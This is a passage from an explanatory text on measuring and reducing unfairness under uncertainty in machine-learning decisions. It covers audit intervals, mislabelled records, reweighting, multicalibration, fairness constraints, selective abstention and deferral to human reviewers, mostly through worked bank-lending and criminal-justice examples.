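The interval in the bank's audit includes zero, so by the usual standard the audit has not shown a gap. It has not shown that the model treats the groups alike either, since a gap of 20 points would also fit the data. To show that the model treats them alike, the auditor first has to decide what range of gaps is too small to matter, then show that the whole interval lies within it. Barrainkua and colleagues call this range a *region of practical equivalence*. They use it to compare two algorithms, but it works equally well for two groups.

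With a limit of 5 points in either direction, the possible conclusions are:

| Measured gap | Has the audit shown a gap? | Has it shown that any gap is under 5 points? |
|---|---|---|
| 10 ± 13 | No | No |
| 10 ± 3 | Yes | No |
| 1 ± 3 | No | Yes |
| 3 ± 1 | Yes | Yes |

The first and third audits both found no significant difference, but only the third is reassuring. For the bank's audit, the simplified Bayesian calculation gives only about a 19% probability that the gap is within the limit. If auditors treat the first result as a pass, a company can pass by testing very few people from the group most at risk.

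Panero and colleagues come close to this mistake when they write that a model can be considered fair, in the sense of statistical significance, if the intervals for all its sensitive attributes include zero. They warn that trivial effects become significant in very large samples. But the opposite problem is more serious for small groups, whose intervals can include zero even when the effect is large.

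Many researchers give no interval. Wilson, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation*, reviewed 28 sets of results on the fairness of hiring tools, 21 of which included no measure of variability. They argue that auditors should borrow from *risk science*, the study of how to assess and communicate risks such as nuclear accidents. An audit would then report how severe a harm is, how likely it is, and how strong the evidence is. They propose an "AI Risk Report Card" for this purpose, but have not yet tested whether it helps its intended users.

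One case study uses a language model, GritLM-7B, to rank equally qualified job candidates whose names suggest different races and sexes. The ratio for each list of 50 selected candidates is the lower group's selection rate divided by the higher group's. Between white and Black men, the ratio averaged 0.763, with an interval of 0.759 to 0.768. An American rule of thumb treats a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of discrimination, and 55% of the lists fell below 0.8. Only 21% fell below a cut-off of 0.666. The sampling margins on these percentages were just over 1 point, so the choice of cut-off affected the result far more than sampling error did.

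The value 0.666 was chosen because 20 selections against 30 was the smallest difference that passed a significance test for a single list. This again mixes up the two conclusions. A split of 22 to 28 in one list may be too small to prove anything, but if the same group keeps coming out behind in thousands of lists, chance is no longer a good explanation.

Another problem with the ratio of the lower rate to the higher one is that it can never be above 1, so chance tends to push it down. If a coin toss decided which of two equally large groups got each of 50 places, the average ratio would be about 0.81, with 48% of lists below 0.8 and about 12% below 0.666. Both percentages would be lower if the 50 places made up a large share of the candidates, so they are not an exact baseline for the case study. Still, the 55% cannot be read as the share of lists in which the language model caused the disparity.

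The direction of the differences is better evidence of bias. In the original experiment by Wilson and Caliskan (2024), the language models significantly preferred white names in 85.1% of tests and Black names in 8.6%. If the differences were due to chance, the models would have preferred each group about equally often.

### When the records are wrong

A margin of error assumes that each person's recorded outcome and group are correct. If the records are wrong, collecting more of them makes the margin smaller without bringing the measured gap closer to the true one.

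Suppose a model approves 80% of good borrowers and 20% of bad borrowers in both groups, so there is no gap. The records are correct for group A, but 15% of the people recorded as good borrowers in group B actually defaulted. An auditor would find that the model approves 0.85 × 80% + 0.15 × 20% = 71% of group B's recorded good borrowers, an apparent gap of 9 points. With enough data, the auditor would become very confident in a gap that doesn't exist. Other patterns of error can hide a real gap.

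This is a serious concern for tools that predict crime, because many researchers and developers use rearrest as a substitute for reoffending. Singh and Castillo object that an arrest is not a conviction and that arrest rates often differ between groups. Even a return to prison can mislead, because courts sometimes take so long that a person returns to prison for a crime committed before the first sentence. Singh and Castillo worked with legal researchers to turn the official definition of reoffending into a set of rules, revised the rules until they matched the researchers' own labels, and checked them against every release from 2010 to 2015. This method removes clerical errors and the problem of rearrests, but it cannot correct for any differences in how often courts convict members of each group.

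An advantage of self-consistency is that calculating it does not require the outcomes of the people in the test set. However, models can still agree on a pattern that comes from faulty training records.

Group membership can be wrong too. A bank that doesn't record ethnicity might guess it from names and addresses. Suppose the model approves 80% of good borrowers in group A and 70% in group B. If 10% of the people whom the bank assigns to group A belong to B, and 30% of those it assigns to B belong to A, the measured rates are 79% and 73%. The gap shrinks from 10 points to 6:

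measured gap = true gap × (1 − 0.1 − 0.3)

An auditor who knows the two error rates can estimate the true gap by dividing the measured gap by 0.6, but must also divide the margin of error by 0.6, which widens a margin of 13 points to about 22.

The correction works only if mistakes in assigning people to groups are unrelated to the model's decisions within each group. This assumption can easily fail when the bank infers group from address. If members of group B who live in richer areas are more likely to get loans, and the bank tends to assign them to group A, the people it still assigns to group B will have an unusually low approval rate. The measured gap could then be larger than the true one.

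When some borrowers' group membership is missing, the auditor can at least calculate the limits of the possible gap. In the original audit, the model approved 800 of 1,000 good borrowers in group A and 35 of 50 in group B. Suppose the audit also included 50 good borrowers who did not state their group, of whom the model approved 40 and refused 10. If all 10 refusals belong to group B and all 40 approvals to group A, group A is ahead by 22 points. If the reverse is true, group B is ahead by 4 points. The missing answers create about as much uncertainty as the small sample does, and the auditor has to allow for both.

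## Can better data or training remove the difference?

When an audit confirms that a bank's model makes worse or less certain predictions for one group, the bank can change the data or the training before it uses the model. The available remedies act on different kinds of uncertainty:

| Remedy | Aleatoric uncertainty | Epistemic uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Data on more people | No change | Falls |
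| Better features | Falls | Often rises, until the bank has enough data on the new features |
| Reweighting | No change | Can fall for one group and rise for another |
| Modelling the noise | No change, but the model estimates it better | No change |
| A fairness constraint in training | Can rise, if the model has to ignore useful information | Can shift from fitting the model to choosing the constraint |
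| Multicalibration | No change | Removes systematic errors about large enough groups |

### More people or better features?

In the earlier job-tenure example, the average aleatoric uncertainty was 0.24 without tenure records and 0.15 with them. Suppose the bank has 100 past customers in group B. Without tenure records, it estimates one repayment rate from all 100, and the variance of that estimate is 0.24/100 = 0.0024. With tenure records, it estimates two rates, each from 50 people.

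| Data on group B | Aleatoric | Epistemic | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 people, no tenure | 0.24 | 0.0024 | 0.2424 |
| 200 people, no tenure | 0.24 | 0.0012 | 0.2412 |
| 100 people, with tenure | 0.15 | 0.0030 | 0.1530 |

Adding tenure records helps far more than doubling the number of customers, even though it increases epistemic uncertainty. Features help more in this example because a single repayment rate is easy to learn from 100 people. A model with hundreds of inputs has much more to learn, so extra people could matter more.

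*Aleatoric and Epistemic Discrimination* offers a rule of thumb. If one group has many more missing features, collecting data will help more than using a more complex model. If the type of model cannot represent the pattern in a group, more data on that group will not help. In experiments by Ceccon and colleagues, removing a whole group often barely changed the gap, which suggests that recruiting more people may not narrow it much.

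### Reweighting and balancing

A bank that cannot collect more data can make the existing data on group B count for more. Suppose it has 900 customers in group A and 100 in group B, and it weights them so that each group has half the total influence. Each person in group A then has a weight of 5/9 and each person in group B a weight of 5. A standard formula gives the number of equally weighted people who would carry as much information about something the two groups share:

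effective number = (sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights) = 1,000² / 2,778 = 360

The bank gets a better fit to group B but a noisier model overall. It could instead *balance* the data by discarding 800 people from group A, which would leave only 200.

*Evaluating the Fairness of Deep Learning Uncertainty Estimates in Medical Image Analysis* (Mehta, Shui and Arbel, 2023) compares ordinary training with data balancing and with GroupDRO, which reweights the groups during training to improve results for the group with the larger error. The methods were tested on diagnosing skin lesions, outlining brain tumours, and predicting the test scores of people with or at risk of Alzheimer's disease.

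The next table shows their results for skin lesions, as accuracy averaged over eight diagnoses.

| Training | Aged 60 or over | Under 60 | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 72.6% | 66.8% | 5.9 |
| Balanced | 63.7% | 66.9% | 3.2 |
| GroupDRO | 72.0% | 71.3% | 0.6 |

Balancing narrowed the gap by making predictions worse for older patients, while GroupDRO narrowed it mostly by improving predictions for younger ones. The worst case was squamous cell carcinoma, a type of skin cancer for which balancing cut the number of training images of older patients from 470 to 52. The ordinary model recognised 20 of 24 test cases in older patients and 13 of 24 in younger ones, while the balanced model recognised 4 and 5. The gap almost disappeared because the balanced model missed most of the cancers in both groups.

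Mehta and colleagues then checked the uncertainty estimates. They collected 60 predictions for each image by running three networks 20 times each, with random parts switched off. They removed the most uncertain predictions and measured the gap again among the rest. If the estimates are good for both groups, accuracy should rise and the gap should shrink.

With ordinary training on skin lesions, removing uncertain predictions narrowed the overall performance gap between age groups. With balanced training data, the gap started smaller but grew as more predictions were removed, so the model was confidently wrong more often about one age group. Balancing had the same effect on Alzheimer's scores and on one of the three tumour measurements. GroupDRO, another training method, gave mixed results on skin lesions. On Alzheimer's scores, it had the lowest error and a smaller gap than the other two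 methods, and removing uncertain predictions narrowed the gap further.

*Uncertainty-based Fairness Measures* (2023) cites this study as showing that reducing bias harms uncertainty estimates. That claim is too general, given the Alzheimer's result. Balancing also reduced the training data from 18,850 images to 8,332 for skin lesions, and from 198 scans to 60 for tumours. This loss of data, rather than a conflict between fairness and uncertainty, could explain the worse estimates. Training an ordinary model on an equally small random sample would have distinguished between the two explanations.

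The tumour results are also weak evidence about demographic groups, because the researchers compared large tumours with small ones. They chose that split because they already knew that models did worse on small tumours.

GroupDRO handles differences in noise between groups poorly. If group B's error is higher only because its features are less informative, the method will keep increasing B's weight even after the model has learned all it can from those features.

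### Modelling the noise

A model can also learn how noisy each person's outcome is. For numerical outcomes such as grades, developers can train it to predict both a central value and a spread, σ, using this penalty:

penalty = log σ + ½ × (error / σ)²

If a prediction is wrong by 1 point, the penalty is 1.31 for a stated spread of 0.5, 0.50 for a spread of 1, and 0.82 for a spread of 2. The penalty is therefore lowest when the model's stated spread matches its typical error. In the earlier exam example, the model would give the smaller group a wider margin than the larger group.

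Rosenblatt and Witter found that training a model to predict the spread of outcomes estimates noise much better than measuring how much an ensemble's members disagree. On crime data, the average penalty was 0.35 for a model that learned the spread and 120 for an ensemble, whose members made similar predictions that didn't closely match the outcomes.

Modelling the noise doesn't reduce it. The apparent gain in fairness from modelling it, seen in predictions of law-school grades, came mostly from blurring those predictions. Rosenblatt and Witter measured methods designed for fairness on the same data without blurring their predictions, so those methods' apparently much worse results are not comparable.

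### Calibrating for many overlapping groups

A model can be calibrated for every large group and still be wrong about smaller groups within them. Suppose a bank gives a score of 60% to 400 applicants, 100 in each combination of sex and housing, and the following shares repay:

| | Owners | Renters | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 70% | 50% | 60% |
| Women | 50% | 70% | 60% |
| All | 60% | 60% | 60% |

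The score is right on average for men, women, owners and renters, but wrong by 10 points for every combination.

Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, introduced *multicalibration*, which requires approximate calibration in every group on a long list. The groups can overlap, and the list could include every combination of four features. In outline, the algorithm works as follows:

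1. Start with any set of scores, such as those of an existing model.
2. For each group on the list, sort its members into score bands.
3. In each band with enough people, compare the average score with the share who repaid.
4. If they differ by more than a chosen tolerance, shift every score in that band by the difference.
5. Repeat until no band needs a shift, because correcting one group can upset another that overlaps with it.

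The process has to end because every shift makes the scores more accurate. If a band contains a share s of all applicants and its scores are wrong by d on average, the shift reduces the mean squared error by s × d². In the example, each combination contains a quarter of the applicants and its scores are off by 0.1, so each of the four shifts reduces the error by 0.0025. Multicalibration therefore need not reduce accuracy, unlike many fairness methods.

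Multicalibration adjusts scores to match actual outcomes within each group on a list, but it can only correct errors that show up in the data. If a group has 24 past customers, its observed repayment rate could easily be 10 percentage points off by luck, and shifting the scores to match it could make them less accurate. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues therefore require every group to make up a minimum share of the population. Their basic upper limit on the data needed (they also prove a tighter one) only doubles when the list grows from 100 groups to 10,000, but it rises 64-fold when the minimum share is halved. As a result, very small groups, which often have the most uncertain predictions, get the least protection.

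Multicalibration also leaves differences in error rates. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues imagine a forecaster who predicts an 80% chance of rain on each of ten days in one city and a 20% chance on each of ten days in another. It rains on eight days in the first city and two in the second. The forecasts were as good as they could be, yet the days that stayed dry had been given an 80% chance of rain in the first city and only 20% in the second. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues argue that such a gap isn't necessarily a sign of discrimination, because nobody could have known in advance which days would be dry.

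### Constraining the training objective

A developer who wants equal selection or error rates anyway can train the model to minimise its error while keeping the gap between groups below a limit. On a newer census income dataset, Rosenblatt and Witter found that one such method reduced the gap between groups in the rate of high-income predictions from 18 percentage points to 4, while the error rate rose only from 22% to 23%. But the gap in how often those predictions were correct grew from 6 points to 20, so a lender who relied on them would be misled more often about one group than the other.

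Fairness constraints do not make predictions more certain. Panero and colleagues concluded in 2026 that a fairness penalty can reduce uncertainty about some of a model's coefficients, but someone has to choose how strict the penalty is, and the data may not show which choice is right. They also suggested that when race or sex is closely related to other features, the constraint forces the model to discard useful information, which leaves more variation unexplained.

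Tahir, Cheng and Liu (2023), in *Fairness through Aleatoric Uncertainty*, tried to avoid this cost by applying the constraint selectively. Their method first varies the mix of groups and outcomes between batches of training data, so that the model relies less on either. A Bayesian neural network then estimates each person's aleatoric uncertainty. A second model aims for accuracy where that uncertainty is low and for equal average loss between groups where it is high, on the grounds that accuracy can't improve much there. (The printed formulas assign the weights the other way round, which appears to be a slip.)

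They report a better balance of accuracy and fairness than seven other methods in most comparisons on census income and German credit data. The results on photographs of celebrities are less convincing:

| Method | Balanced accuracy | Gap in true positive rates | Average of true and false positive gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| FairBatch | 56% | 3.5 points | 4.7 points |
| FairMixup | 55% | 4.4 points | 4.1 points |
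| Tahir and colleagues | 60% | 2.1 points | 10.8 points |

Random guessing would give a balanced accuracy of 50%, so all three models performed poorly. By the paper's definitions, an average gap of 10.8 points and a true positive gap of 2.1 points imply a false positive gap of about 20 points, compared with 6 for FairBatch and 4 for FairMixup.

Tahir and colleagues argue that equalising the average loss between groups equalises their error rates, but this is not true in general. Suppose a bank uses a model to predict whether applicants will repay a loan, and half of each group would repay. In group A, the model predicts a 90% chance of repayment for those who would repay and 60% for those who would not. In group B, it predicts 40% and 10%. The average loss is the same in both groups, but if the bank approves applicants above 50%, it approves everyone in group A and nobody in group B.

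### How fair could any model be?

*Aleatoric and Epistemic Discrimination* offers a way to tell whether a better method could remove a trade-off between accuracy and fairness that several methods leave. It estimates the highest accuracy any classifier could reach with the available features while keeping the gap between groups below a given limit. Aleatoric discrimination determines this maximum, and epistemic discrimination is how far a real model's accuracy falls below it.

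The bank in the earlier example has 100 applicants in each group and knows only whether each applicant's score is 80% or 20%. Approving only the high scorers gives the right decision for 80% of applicants but violates equalized odds. The most accurate way to satisfy equalized odds is to approve 68% of group A's high scorers, all of group B's high scorers and 8% of group B's low scorers. The bank then approves 54% of good borrowers and 14% of bad ones in both groups, and makes the right decision for 73% of applicants. If its current model satisfies equalized odds with an accuracy of 70%, better training could add at most 3 points while still satisfying equalized odds. Features that perfectly predicted repayment would raise the maximum accuracy to 100%.

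Real data have too many possible classifiers to check one by one, so the researchers describe each classifier by how often it gives each prediction to people with each combination of group and true outcome. Many such descriptions match no possible classifier. If the features had nothing to do with the outcome, for example, no classifier could approve good borrowers more often than bad ones. The algorithm finds the most accurate description that meets the fairness limit, checks whether a classifier using the available features could achieve it, and adds a rule against it if not. It repeats this until a description passes or it reaches a set number of rounds, so the result may slightly overstate what is possible.

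On the census income and COMPAS data, two existing fairness methods came very close to the ceiling. The researchers concluded that developing more methods for these standard datasets would bring diminishing returns. But they deliberately removed the problem of limited data by training and testing the models on the same full dataset. A model trained by a bank with 50 customers from group B could still fall well short of the ceiling.

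They then deleted features at random, removing 10% of the values for men or white defendants and up to 70% for women or Black defendants, and filled each gap with the most common value. This lowered both the ceiling and the accuracy of the fairness method they tested. Because the constraint requires similar error rates, poor data on one group also made predictions worse for the other. Better training could not raise the ceiling again, although a better way of filling the gaps might have kept it higher.

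### Should unavoidable errors count?

A developer could choose not to equalise unavoidable errors. *Accounting for Model Uncertainty in Algorithmic Discrimination* (Ali, Lahoti and Gummadi, 2021) proposes equalising only the errors that come from epistemic uncertainty, because equalising all errors can change decisions about people whose cases are clear. On an artificial dataset, a conventional method for equalising errors reduced accuracy from 89% to 77% because it rejected many people who were clearly positive cases.

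One method is to find many models with almost the same accuracy and call a person's case *ambiguous* if any two of the models disagree about it. For each decision, the system picks one of the models at random, with probabilities chosen to equalise the groups' error rates among ambiguous cases. For example, if one model's false positive rate is 10 points higher for group A and another's is 5 points higher for group B, using the first a third of the time and the second two thirds of the time cancels the difference. The choice of model affects only applicants with ambiguous cases, many of whom have some chance of approval.

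On COMPAS, one version of the method classified half the defendants as ambiguous. The table shows the gaps between Black and white defendants, in percentage points.

| Method | False positive gap, everyone | False negative gap, everyone | False positive gap, ambiguous cases | False negative gap, ambiguous cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most accurate model | 19 | 33 | 11 | 15 |
| Conventional fairness method | 2 | 3 | 34 | 42 |
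| Ali and colleagues | 14 | 26 | 1 | 3 |

All three methods were about 65% to 66% accurate. The proposal worked as designed, but most of the overall gap remained. A faster version classified only 12% of defendants as ambiguous and left the overall gap unchanged. The argument for the proposal is stronger on New York police stops. The conventional method reduced the false positive gap from 28 points to 4 but lowered accuracy from 75% to 65%, while the proposal reduced the gap to 24 points and accuracy to 73%.

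The main objection is that unavoidable errors also harm people. A defendant whom a judge wrongly detains loses the same freedom whether the models disagreed about the case or all made the same mistake. If unavoidable mistakes fall mostly on Black defendants, the fact that they are unavoidable does not make their distribution fair. But it does make changing the model an inefficient way to correct the imbalance, and better information or a less harmful decision might work better.

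Agreement between models is also weak evidence that an error was unavoidable, since the models may share a limitation or have been trained on the same faulty labels. Ali and colleagues assume that their models are flexible enough to fit the data, but their main experiments use only linear models.

Even if errors are correctly classified as avoidable or unavoidable, the classification holds only for the features the bank chooses to record. If the bank stopped recording job tenure for group B, more of its errors about that group would become unavoidable, and this proposal would require it to equalise fewer errors.

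## Does it help to withhold uncertain predictions?

Better data and training still leave some predictions uncertain, so a bank may use only the more certain ones. Under *selective abstention*, the system withholds any prediction whose uncertainty exceeds a threshold, and a person usually decides the case unaided. This generally makes the remaining predictions more accurate on average, but it can widen differences between groups.

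### How selective abstention works

1. Calculate each applicant's probability of repaying and the uncertainty of that prediction, for example its entropy.
2. Choose a threshold, often by deciding what share of cases the system should answer.
3. If the uncertainty is below the threshold, use the prediction.
4. Otherwise, withhold the prediction and pass the file to a loan officer.

*Unequal Uncertainty* (Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2025) describes the result of withholding predictions as a two-track process, in which some people get decisions made with the help of a model and others don't. A threshold of 0.9 bits of entropy withholds every prediction with a probability between about 32% and 68%. It would withhold the predictions for both of the original applicants who scored 0.6, even though the five models agreed about one of them.

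Suppose the bank's scores are calibrated within two groups of 100 applicants:

| Score | Applicants in A | Would repay | Applicants in B | Would repay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 40 | 36 | 10 | 9 |
| 60% | 20 | 12 | 30 | 18 |
| 10% | 40 | 4 | 60 | 6 |

If the bank approves everyone who scores above 50%, it is right for 84% of group A and 81% of group B. If it withholds every score of 60%, the remaining decisions are right 90% of the time in both groups, so withholding them seems to remove the gap.

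Among good borrowers, though, abstention widens the gap in error rates between the groups. Before abstention, the model refused 4 of 52 good borrowers in group A (8%) and 6 of 33 in group B (18%). Among those who still get a prediction, it refuses 4 of 40 in group A (10%) and 6 of 15 in group B (40%). The same ten people are refused in both cases. The rate for group B rose because 18 good borrowers whom the model would have approved now go to the loan officer instead. Error rates on answered cases therefore don't show how the whole process treats each group.

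### When confidence is misleading

In the bank example, more confident predictions were more likely to be right in both groups. Abstention can do more harm when this isn't true. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, analysed the problem using *margins*. If p is the probability that a model gives to the label it predicts, its confidence is:

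confidence = ½ × ln(p / (1 − p))

The confidence is 0 when p is 50% and 1 when p is about 88%. The margin equals the confidence when the prediction is right and the negative of the confidence when it is wrong. If a system gives a prediction only when its confidence is at least 1, the prediction is therefore right when the margin is 1 or more, wrong when it is −1 or less, and withheld in between.

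Suppose the margins are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of 1 in group A and −0.25 in group B. The model then does worse than chance on group B.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without abstention | 84% | 40% |
| Share answered correctly | 50% | 11% |
| Share answered wrongly | 2% | 23% |
| Share withheld | 48% | 67% |
| Accuracy of the answers given | 96% | 32% |

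With these distributions, the odds that a prediction with confidence c is right are e^(2 × mean × c). In group A that is e^(2c), which is what the model's probability implies, so the model is calibrated for this group. In group B it is e^(−0.5c), so the model is wrong more often when it is more confident. When it gives a probability of 88% in this group, it is right only 38% of the time.

Jones and colleagues proved a more general result for symmetric margin distributions whose cumulative distribution has a concave logarithm up to the mean, such as the normal distribution. For these distributions, raising the threshold steadily improves accuracy if the model is right at least half the time before it withholds any predictions, and steadily reduces it otherwise.

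Abstention can also widen the accuracy gap between groups when the model does better than chance on the less accurately predicted group. If group B's mean margin were 0.25, abstention would raise its accuracy from 60% to 68%, a smaller gain than group A's.

### What happened on real data

Jones and colleagues tested five datasets in which a misleading clue usually accompanies the right answer. In one, the task was to detect fluid around the lungs in chest X-rays. Doctors often treat this condition with a chest tube, so a model can learn to look for the tube and miss patients who haven't been treated yet. The researchers strengthened this pattern by selecting training images so that the presence of a support device matched the diagnosis in 90% of them.

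Each group is one combination of the right answer and the clue. The last column shows what happened to the group with the lowest initial accuracy as the model answered fewer cases.

| Dataset | Task | Misleading clue | Accuracy on the worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | Is this celebrity blond? | Gender | Fell |
| Waterbirds | Is this a waterbird or a landbird? | Background | Mixed |
| CheXpert-device | Is there fluid around the lungs? | Support device | Mixed |
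| CivilComments | Is this comment toxic? | Mention of Christianity | Mixed |
| MultiNLI | How are two sentences logically related? | Negation words | Rose slowly |

Average accuracy rose on all five datasets. On MultiNLI, withholding the most uncertain half of the predictions raised accuracy from 65% to 75% in the worst group and from 77% to 95% in the next-worst.

The researchers also compared each model with a hypothetical one that gave the same total numbers of right and wrong answers but spread its abstentions across groups at random. The worst group did substantially better under the hypothetical model.

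Only CelebA involves a demographic attribute, and even there the groups are defined partly by the correct label. The worst-performing group was blond men, who appeared in 1,387 of the 162,770 training photos. Accuracy on blond men is the true positive rate for men, which can be very low even if the model is calibrated for men as a whole. Within-group calibration guarantees that abstention won't reduce accuracy for men as a whole, but it doesn't guarantee this for blond men, just as it didn't for group B's good borrowers in the bank example.

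As a remedy, Jones and colleagues trained models with GroupDRO, the reweighting method that Mehta and colleagues also tested. This made accuracy more similar across groups before any abstention. Withholding uncertain predictions then improved accuracy for the worst group on all five datasets, at about the same rate as random abstention across groups would have. GroupDRO requires group labels during training, and a bank may not have them.

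### Fewer errors, similar imbalances

On the newer census income data in Rosenblatt and Witter's benchmark, using the best uncertainty estimate to decide which predictions to withhold cut the error rate from 22% to 18% and left predictions for 83% of cases. But the gap between groups in the rate of high-income predictions went from 18 percentage points to 19. Withholding predictions at random gave a gap of 17 points, and all these differences were within the variation between runs. Across the five datasets with yes-or-no outcomes, withholding uncertain predictions sometimes narrowed this gap and sometimes widened it, much as random withholding did.

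This surprised Rosenblatt and Witter, because Cooper and colleagues had reported that predictions were close to fair once a system abstained on arbitrary cases. But that study's corrected error rates also show large gaps on COMPAS after abstention, so the two studies' results conflict less than they seem to.

Lenders, Pugnana and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers*, found a clearer harm in the same income data. When a random forest made predictions for only 80% of cases, its accuracy rose from 78% to 83%. But the share of high earners it missed fell only for white men and rose for other groups. Abstention widened the gap between white men and Black women to 40 percentage points. Rosenblatt and Witter had found almost no change in a similar gap, but they compared only two groups, while Lenders and colleagues compared every combination of sex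 and three racial categories.

Lenders and colleagues also built a system that withholds predictions that look discriminatory. It first looks for suspicious patterns, such as the model predicting low incomes for Black women managers in their thirties more often than for other managers of that age. It then finds the ten white men and the ten other people in the training data who are most similar to the person being assessed. If the share of high earners differs between these two groups by more than 30 percentage points, the system treats the prediction as unfair. It withholds unfair predictions made with high confidence and can reverse unfair predictions that are uncertain.

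This halved the gap in missed high earners to 20 points, with an accuracy of 80%. Some of the improvement is automatic, because a withheld prediction no longer counts towards the gap. The benefit to the people concerned depends on what a reviewer does next. The system gives the reviewer its reasons, which could help. In one case, many of the similar white men worked longer hours and had more education than the woman, so a low-income prediction might be justified. In another, the men matched the woman on both. The researchers did not test whether real reviewers would make better decisions with this information.

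### Who decides the withheld cases?

In the bank example, the loan officer receives 20 applicants from group A, of whom 12 would repay, and 30 from group B, of whom 18 would repay. The next table shows the share of all good borrowers who end up refused.

| Who decides the withheld cases | Group A | Group B | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model, as before | 8% | 18% | 10 |
| An officer who approves every good borrower | 8% | 18% | 10 |
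| An officer who approves half the good borrowers in each group | 19% | 45% | 26 |
| An officer who refuses everyone | 31% | 73% | 42 |

An officer who treats the two groups identically can still widen the gap, because a larger share of group B's good borrowers depends on the officer's decision. Even an officer who makes no mistakes can't close the gap, because the model's confident refusals still stand. The model would have been right about 60% of the withheld cases, so withholding predictions improves overall accuracy only if the officer is right more often than that.

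Withholding an uncertain prediction and leaving the decision to a person is far from guaranteed to help. Sargeant and colleagues point out that a lender or judge can't predict the future any better than the model can. If the person has only the file that the model used, aleatoric uncertainty limits them both. An interview might help if it revealed new information.

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied bail judges who could override an algorithm. When they overrode it, 90% of the judges performed worse than the algorithm, and most overrides were no better than random. The other 10% of judges beat the algorithm on accuracy and fairness. Sargeant and colleagues cite this as evidence about lenders, but the study is about bail. The results also may not carry over to unaided decisions, because the judges had seen the algorithm's recommendation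 and chose when to depart from it. They do suggest that the choice of reviewer matters a great deal, although Sargeant and colleagues note that nobody has worked out how to identify the better decision-makers in advance.

A reviewer's accuracy can also depend on which cases the system withholds. In a user study, *Too Much of the Same* (2026) found that when most of the cases passed to participants had the same right answer, participants made more mistakes on those cases. After a long run of identical answers, they were more likely to switch to a wrong answer, perhaps because the run seemed too long to be right. The researchers consider this explanation unproven. If it is correct, a loan officer who receives mostly good borrowers could start refusing some of them.

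### Learning to defer

A system can take the reviewer's strengths and weaknesses into account when choosing which predictions to withhold. Ordinary abstention applies the same penalty to every withheld case. *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) replaced this penalty with the loss from the human's decision, and called the method *learning to defer*. Suppose a model is 70% likely to be right about each of two applicants, and the loan officer is right 80% of the time about people like the first and 60% about people like the second. Ordinary abstention with a threshold of 75% withholds both predictions, whereas a system that has learned to defer passes only the first applicant to the officer.

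A model can be justified in deferring to a human more often for one group than for another. Madras and colleagues give the example of a doctor who is biased against one group of patients. A less biased model should pass fewer of that group's cases to the doctor, even if it is uncertain about them. Madras and colleagues also proved that their method for deciding when to defer is equivalent to ordinary abstention when the human's expected loss is the same in every case.

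They tested the method on COMPAS and on health insurance records. In one experiment, they made a simulated human unreliable by reversing 30% of its decisions about younger defendants or about male patients. The system learned to defer less often in those cases and more often in the others. For any given share of deferred cases, it was more accurate than ordinary abstention, and the best combinations of model and simulated human did better than either alone.

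The size of these gains may not carry over to real decisions. The simulated humans were neural networks given one extra piece of information, which on COMPAS was whether the defendant later committed a violent offence. No judge could know that at the time. The method also assumes that human accuracy stays the same whichever cases the system defers, and *Too Much of the Same* casts doubt on that.

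Combining a fair model with a fair human does not guarantee a fair result, as *A Unifying Post-Processing Framework for Multi-Objective Learn-to-Defer Problems* (2024) shows with a counterexample. In a similar example, each group has two good borrowers, and a model and a loan officer would each approve one of the two. In group A they would approve different people, so both are approved if the model defers to the officer on the one it would reject. In group B they would approve the same person, so no deferral rule can get the other approved. The combined system then approves 100% of good borrowers in group A and 50% in group B, even though the model and the officer each satisfy equal opportunity alone.

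### Should every group be deferred equally often?

*The Coverage-Deferral Trade-Off* (2025) proposes the *deferral gap*, the difference between groups in the share of cases deferred to a human, as a separate measure of fairness. Measures based only on the model's predicted labels miss this difference, because deferring a case doesn't change its predicted label. In one experiment on German credit data, a system with a separate uncertainty threshold for each sex deferred 39.1% of one sex and 14.4% of the other. The test set contained only 200 people, so these figures are uncertain.

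A deferral gap can protect a group or burden it. It can protect the group because a poor automated prediction may be worse than none. In the margin example, the model is right for only 40% of group B. An officer deciding at random would be right for about 50%, so the bank would do better to withhold all of that group's predictions. But deferral can also mean days or weeks of delay, extra paperwork and exposure to a reviewer's prejudice.

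Reviewer accuracy and capacity help determine which effect is larger. In most of the paper's simulations, reviewers were equally accurate for both groups, and the choice of deferral rule had almost no effect on the final gaps in error rates. When reviewers were 85% accurate for the group deferred more often and 95% accurate for the other, deferral made the accuracy gap up to 2.2 times as large. In another simulation, reviewers could handle only 10% of cases and the system refused the remaining deferred cases by default, which made the accuracy gap about 40% larger than with unlimited capacity.

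Models can also defer more often for one group because its cases are harder. *Knowing When to Defer* (2025) tested models that predict how pupils will answer mathematics questions. When the models withheld about 20% of predictions overall, they withheld 19–22% for every gender category, but 15–18% for pupils in school years 5 to 8 and 22–29% for those in years 9 to 11. The researchers think this age difference is probably because older pupils get harder questions, and they don't consider it unfair. They could test that explanation by comparing pupils of different ages on equally difficult questions.

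A developer can make a system defer at the same rate for both groups. *From Soft Classifiers to Hard Decisions* (2018) shows how to do this while also giving both groups the same distribution of scores among the remaining cases. *Classification with abstention but without disparities* (2021) lets the developer set each group's deferral rate while also meeting a fairness constraint on the answered cases. But equal deferral rates can force the system to keep poor predictions about one group or withhold good ones about another.

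Withholding uncertain predictions doesn't necessarily help small subgroups, about which there is often little evidence. *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026) proposes that when there is little evidence about a subgroup, the system should rely on the broader groups to which its members belong. The system would abstain only when the evidence rules out treating everyone in the subgroup alike. Members of small subgroups would then get predictions as often as other people, but if they differ from the broader group, those predictions could be wrong until the system had enough data to detect the difference.

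## Do prediction sets with equal coverage treat groups fairly?

A system that is unsure about a case can list several possible labels instead of withholding its prediction. This list is called a *prediction set*, and a longer one signals more uncertainty. *Coverage* is the share of cases in which the set contains the true label. Even when coverage is equal across groups, the sets may have to be much longer for one group than for another, which makes that group's sets less useful to decision-makers.

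### How conformal prediction builds a set

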